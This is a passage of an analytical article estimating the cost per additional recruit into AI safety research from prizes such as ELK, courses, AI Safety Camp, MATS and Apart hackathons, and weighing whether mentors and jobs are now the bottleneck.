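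Entrants' time is harder to include. If each proposal took 20 hours, entrants spent nearly 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work, worth $197,000 at $50 an hour. Adding this to the prize money would count part of it twice, because the prizes were partly payment for those hours. A funder calculating its own cost per recruit should count the prizes and the judging. The contest's total cost to everyone involved was $236,000, counting the judging and the entrants' hours but not the prizes, which only moved money from one group to another. People whose proposals won nothing bore more than half of that total.

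Crediting half the prize money to research is probably generous, since ARC had already considered most of the approaches it received. It would be fairer to credit the amount ARC would have paid for the new ideas without gaining any recruits.

If a contest brings someone into the field a year early, and a funder expects ten useful years from a recruit, that person counts as a tenth of an additional recruit. If ELK produced one additional recruit and brought three other people in a year early, counting those three lowers the cost per recruit from $274,000 to $211,000. A funder who thinks the next four years will decide how AI turns out might count each of the three as a quarter of a recruit, which lowers the cost to $157,000.

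### A course and a research camp

BlueDot's 2022 course cost about £440 a student, or £150,000 for 342 places. BlueDot credited the course with 20 additional recruits, so each cost about £7,500, or roughly $10,000 at the time. To match that cost per recruit, the ELK contest would have needed 27 additional recruits, more than the number of named winners who could have been newcomers.

The £440 may not include all the staff time. Two people at BlueDot spent two weeks assessing applications, and one spent three months on logistics. Even if the £440 includes none of these four months of work, adding them at £5,000 a month would raise the cost per recruit by only £1,000. BlueDot's estimate of 20 recruits is less certain, but it would have to be more than five times too high for the course to cost as much per recruit as ELK, if ELK produced five recruits.

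AI Safety Camp puts people interested in the field into small teams, each with a research mentor, for a few weeks. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which the camp's organisers commissioned, traced 101 participants from three online camps. After the camp, 21 of them published work on AI or AI safety for the first time, not counting their camp projects. Eight of those 21 (7.9% of all 101) had no earlier research experience in AI or a related field and had plausibly changed careers because of the camp. Arb settled on a rate of 5–10% for such career changes.

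Research experience is only a rough guide to what people would have done without the camp. Somebody with none may have been set on AI safety for years, and an experienced machine-learning researcher may have switched to safety only because of the camp. Arb also surveyed participants from all the camps. Of the 24 who replied, four called the camp pivotal and eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. If none of the people who didn't reply changed careers because of the camp, only 1.6% of all participants did.

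The organisers proposed spending $60,000 to $300,000 a year on about 100 participants. From those budgets, Arb estimated a cost per new researcher of $6,000 to $60,000, with middle cases of $12,000 and $30,000. If 1.6% of participants became new researchers, the range would be about $38,000 to $188,000. Arb also applied results from smaller, earlier camps to budgets for future ones, and a camp that triples in size may have to accept people who are less likely to stay.

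For comparison, Arb Research looked at Long-Term Future Fund grants that paid people to learn the skills for safety research. These averaged $53,000 a year, so even if every grant had produced a new researcher, the cost per researcher would have been higher than Arb's middle estimates for the camp.

Arb classes camps and courses as "push" programmes, which help people through a stage of training, and prizes and salaries as "pull", which reward people who have already completed it. A prize has the advantage that its organiser doesn't pay for unsuccessful work, but the money goes to the entrants who needed the least help.

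### The MATS fellowship

MATS, the fellowship that Sam Marks and Hoagy Cunningham went through, spends far more on each person. In summer 2026, it gave fellows a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 computing budget for 12 weeks, along with housing, meals, travel and a research manager. That is at least $27,000 per fellow, before the cost of staff and offices. MATS has trained about 450 people and reports that 80% of those who finished before 2025 now work directly in AI safety or security.

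The 80% is probably about right. An earlier survey, *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024), found that 78% of the 72 alumni who replied were working on alignment. Fewer than half had replied, so the share for all alumni could have been anywhere from 36% to 90%. But Christopher Clay's analysis of more than 600 fellows, which did not rely on survey replies, reached a similar figure. He did the analysis quickly, partly with AI tools, and without a formal definition of safety work. He also estimated that about 4.5% of the fellows worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams.

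None of these figures allows for what the fellows would have done without the fellowship. According to MATS (2026), about 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 programme and about 120 received offers. People who can beat those odds usually have other ways into the field. The cost per additional recruit is the cost per fellow divided by how much the fellowship raises the chance of joining, so at $27,000 a fellow it would be:

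- $54,000 if the fellowship raises the chance by 50 percentage points
- $135,000 if it raises it by 20 points
- $450,000 if it raises it by six points, as BlueDot's estimate implies for its course.

Part of the money buys research, as ARC's did. MATS fellows have co-authored more than 150 papers, so counting the whole $27,000 as recruitment spending overstates the cost of recruitment.

In late 2025 MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped them, and 123 replied. The most common answer was better research or technical skills (32 people), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional contacts (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). MATS treats the survey as an upper bound on its effect, because satisfied alumni are more likely to reply. A prize can also strengthen a CV, but a judge who has read one proposal cannot write the kind of reference that a mentor can after working with someone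 for 12 weeks.

| Route | People | Cost | Later in safety work | Does the figure allow for what would have happened anyway? | Cost per additional recruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELK prize | 197 proposals | $274,000 | Unknown for most entrants | No | $55,000 to $274,000, for five recruits or one |
| BlueDot course, 2022 | 342 | £440 each | 123 (36%) | Yes, using plans recorded beforehand | About $10,000 |
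| AI Safety Camp | About 100 a year | $600 to $3,000 each | 17 of 24 survey respondents, including side projects | No, but Arb estimated it separately | $12,000 to $30,000 |
| MATS | About 450 | At least $27,000 each | About 80% | No | $54,000 or more, if it raises the chance of joining by 50 points |

The course looks by far the cheapest, but many people need more than one of these programmes. Marks, for example, won $20,000 from ARC and then received up to $22,000 as a MATS fellow. In Clay's data, 15% of MATS alumni had already completed another fellowship, and 7% did one afterwards. If a $10,000 recruit from a course goes on to a $27,000 fellowship, the field spends $37,000 on that person. Someone recruited through a prize who can go straight into a job doesn't need a later programme, so a prize could be worth more per recruit than a course.

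### A competition in research years

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety modelled the costs of several of its own programmes, including a competition, using a different measure. It counted research years, weighted by the researcher's type and ability and the subject's relevance. One unit is a year's work by an average research scientist on making models robust to deliberately misleading inputs.

| Programme | Cost | Weighted research years gained | Years per $1 million |
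|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Workshop at a machine-learning conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at the same conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| A talented scientist's work for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

Contestants in the Trojan Detection Challenge looked for hidden behaviour planted in a neural network. The Center assumed that the scientists, professors and PhD students who took part would shift 2% of their later research to this subject, and that engineers would shift none. It counted a professor as ten scientists and an engineer as a tenth of a scientist. The competition attracted many engineers and the conference events attracted more professors, which explains part of the gap. Nobody has checked the 2% assumption against the contestants' later work.

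In this model, a prize's yield depends heavily on its subject. The Center considered a hypothetical prize for making AI systems averse to gaining power, a subject it rated ten times as relevant as planted behaviour. With a smaller purse, that prize would yield 9,900 years per $1 million, about 25 times as many as the real competition. The Center did not conclude that prizes waste money, partly because a cheap social event is hard to scale up.

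Holton, one of Arb's two authors, converted the estimate for AI Safety Camp into the same unit. He assumed that a recruit does ten years of useful research, so at $30,000 per recruit the camp yields about 333 years of research per $1 million. On the same assumption, ELK yielded about 110 years per $1 million if it brought in three additional recruits, and 36 if it brought in one. The weights are too speculative to make the gap between 333 and 390 meaningful, but ELK's figures are low enough to suggest that a contest has to bring in several people to compete with a camp.

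### Contests with a next step

Most alignment prizes end when the organiser pays the winners. Apart Research, a non-profit, instead uses weekend hackathons to choose people for longer programmes. Teams write a short research report in about 48 hours, and Apart invites the most promising to its Studio, where they spend four to six weeks developing their idea into a research proposal. Some then join a fellowship for four to six months to turn the proposal into a paper.

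| Stage | Total by November 2025 | Apart's estimate of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hackathon | Over 5,000 participants at 45 events | $12,500 per event for 300 or more people |
| Report | 485 reports | Included in the event |
| Studio | 45 participants | $1,000 each |
| Fellowship | 105 fellows | $5,000 each |
| Job | 30 placements at over 20 organisations | None given |

More people have gone through the fellowship than the Studio because Apart added the Studio only in late 2024. At Apart's recent costs, all these stages together would cost about $1.1 million, or $38,000 per placement. If about a fifth of the placements were additional recruits, as in BlueDot's study, each additional recruit would have cost roughly $190,000. That is no cheaper than ELK's cost per additional recruit if it brought in two. But Apart's fellows also produced 22 peer-reviewed publications, and former participants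 may have found jobs Apart doesn't know about.

Hackathons are a cheap way to see people's work. Apart Research spends about $42 per participant, while ARC paid nearly $1,400 in awards for every proposal it received. The research programmes that follow hackathons are more expensive. Apart once said that most of its staff's hours went into these programmes rather than the hackathons it was better known for.

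The hackathons reach newcomers. *Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety* describes one site where 33 people came on the first day and 25 of them submitted a report. Of the 13 who answered a survey beforehand, nine had done no more than take a course or read about AI safety, and two had published something on it. The organiser had never been to a hackathon before.

METR, which tests what AI systems can do, has used Apart's hackathons to collect test tasks and look for people to hire. According to Apart Research, one participant, Sami Jawhar, joined METR largely because of a hackathon project. Another, Luke Marks, estimated that the fellowship had advanced his career by one and a half to two years. If a recruit is assumed to contribute ten useful years, that gain equals up to a fifth of an additional recruit. Apart chose both as success stories, so they don't show what its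 programmes usually do for participants.

An organiser can also offer a job. In 2026 the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel ran *Blog prize for the big questions about AI*, openly to find a research collaborator. He offered $20,000 for essays of up to 1,000 words on subjects such as how AI companies will make money and how the OpenAI Foundation should spend its wealth, so this was not an alignment prize. He expected a job advertisement to bring in 1,000 CVs, from which he could not judge whether anyone could pull together a lot of technical material. He told people not to let a lack of expertise put them off, and limited them to one entry each.

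Dwarkesh Patel received over 600 essays, at about $33 in prize money per essay. First prize went to an assistant professor at Johns Hopkins, second to a co-founder of an AI start-up, and third to a student in a public policy master's program. Patel did not announce a hire in *Blog prize winners*. The top two winners already had careers they might not want to leave, so he may have had to look further down the list for a collaborator. ARC had the same difficulty with the ELK winners.

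ARC's newest contest, on random neural networks, offers entrants no next step, and ARC did not list hiring among its reasons for holding it. The prizes that AIcrowd, the host platform, has announced are all cash. A new round of awards raised the total to over $150,000, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) set 17 October as the closing date.

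Christiano has returned to ARC as executive director, and in *Returning to ARC* he expects the organisation to grow rapidly and plans another hiring round for researchers within months. ARC also supervises MATS fellows, who are expected to have a strong mathematical background, according to MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*. People who do well in the contest can apply in the ordinary way, but ARC could easily have promised the top entrants an interview. In 2022, an hour-long interview for each of the 56 award-winning proposals would have taken one researcher about a week and a half.

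A paid fellowship is a more expensive next step. Suppose a contest finds additional recruits at $91,000 each, and the organiser then offers some entrants a $27,000 research fellowship. The average cost per additional recruit falls only if a fellowship raises its holder's chance of joining the field by more than about 30 percentage points (27,000 ÷ 91,000). An increase that large is plausible for a talented outsider with no contacts, but unlikely for someone who already has an offer from a lab.

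### More applicants than places

All these costs are based on the assumption that each recruit adds one person to the field. That may no longer be true if people who want to do the work outnumber the mentors and jobs. MATS had about 18 applicants for every offer in summer 2026, and about 100 mentors for 120 places. Apart says it is at capacity and cannot support all the qualified people who apply. One AI safety organisation recently received 670 applications for one post, and one hiring manager routinely finds at least 20 candidates in a round who look ready to start.

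A contest that adds ten good applicants to the 2,200 at MATS doesn't increase the number of places, which is about 120. If ELK recruited three people but two of them took jobs that equally able applicants would have filled, the field gained one researcher, and the cost per added researcher goes back up from $91,000 to $274,000. The same applies to courses and camps, so BlueDot's $10,000 may also be too low.

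Fellowships are expanding. MATS (2026) has moved to three programmes a year, Anthropic has taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025, and OpenAI (2026) started a safety fellowship in September. But as the number of fellows grows, so will competition for permanent posts. If MATS takes 120 people three times a year and 80% of them stay in AI safety, it will add almost 290 researchers a year to a field that had about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025. AI may also reduce the number of junior posts. Christiano, for example, wants to hire an engineer to automate as much of ARC's research as possible.

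Asya Bergal disputes that people are plentiful, arguing in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that helping others into the field is badly underrated. Bergal works at Coefficient Giving, on the team that funds this work and gave away more than $150 million in 2025. The argument is that someone who persuades an equally able friend to join the field for life adds a whole career to it, which is more than they could achieve by doing research themselves in the same time. A colleague quoted in the post describes a field full of projects that lack a founder or would do much better with a couple of strong hires.

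Both sides can be right, because a large number of applications is weak evidence that many of the applicants can do the job. Some posts stay open for months despite hundreds of applicants, partly because employers would rather wait than hire the wrong person. One organisation found that candidates with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in trial work, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. A contest that only brings in more applicants makes hiring harder, but one that gives good evidence of ability could help fill a post that would otherwise stay empty.

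There is little sign that contests have recruited many people into AI safety. In 2023 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, to name the main influences on their careers. A quarter put a university group among their top four, and a fifth named 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice. Bergal's list of the most common answers includes influences that only five people named, but no contest. The funder chose whom to ask, partly to evaluate its own grants, so the survey may have missed people who came in by unusual routes. Small programmes also ranked low, with six mentions for MATS and five for BlueDot's online course. Still, the ELK contest had taken place only a year earlier, and a major source of recruits would probably have appeared on the list.

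More money could create jobs fairly quickly, but it cannot produce experienced mentors as fast, which supports Slepnev's wish to pay for mentoring. Recruits can eventually become mentors. Alex Turner won his share of the AI Alignment Prize in early 2019 and began supervising junior researchers in 2023. A contest held now would increase the demand for mentors several years before any of its winners could become one.
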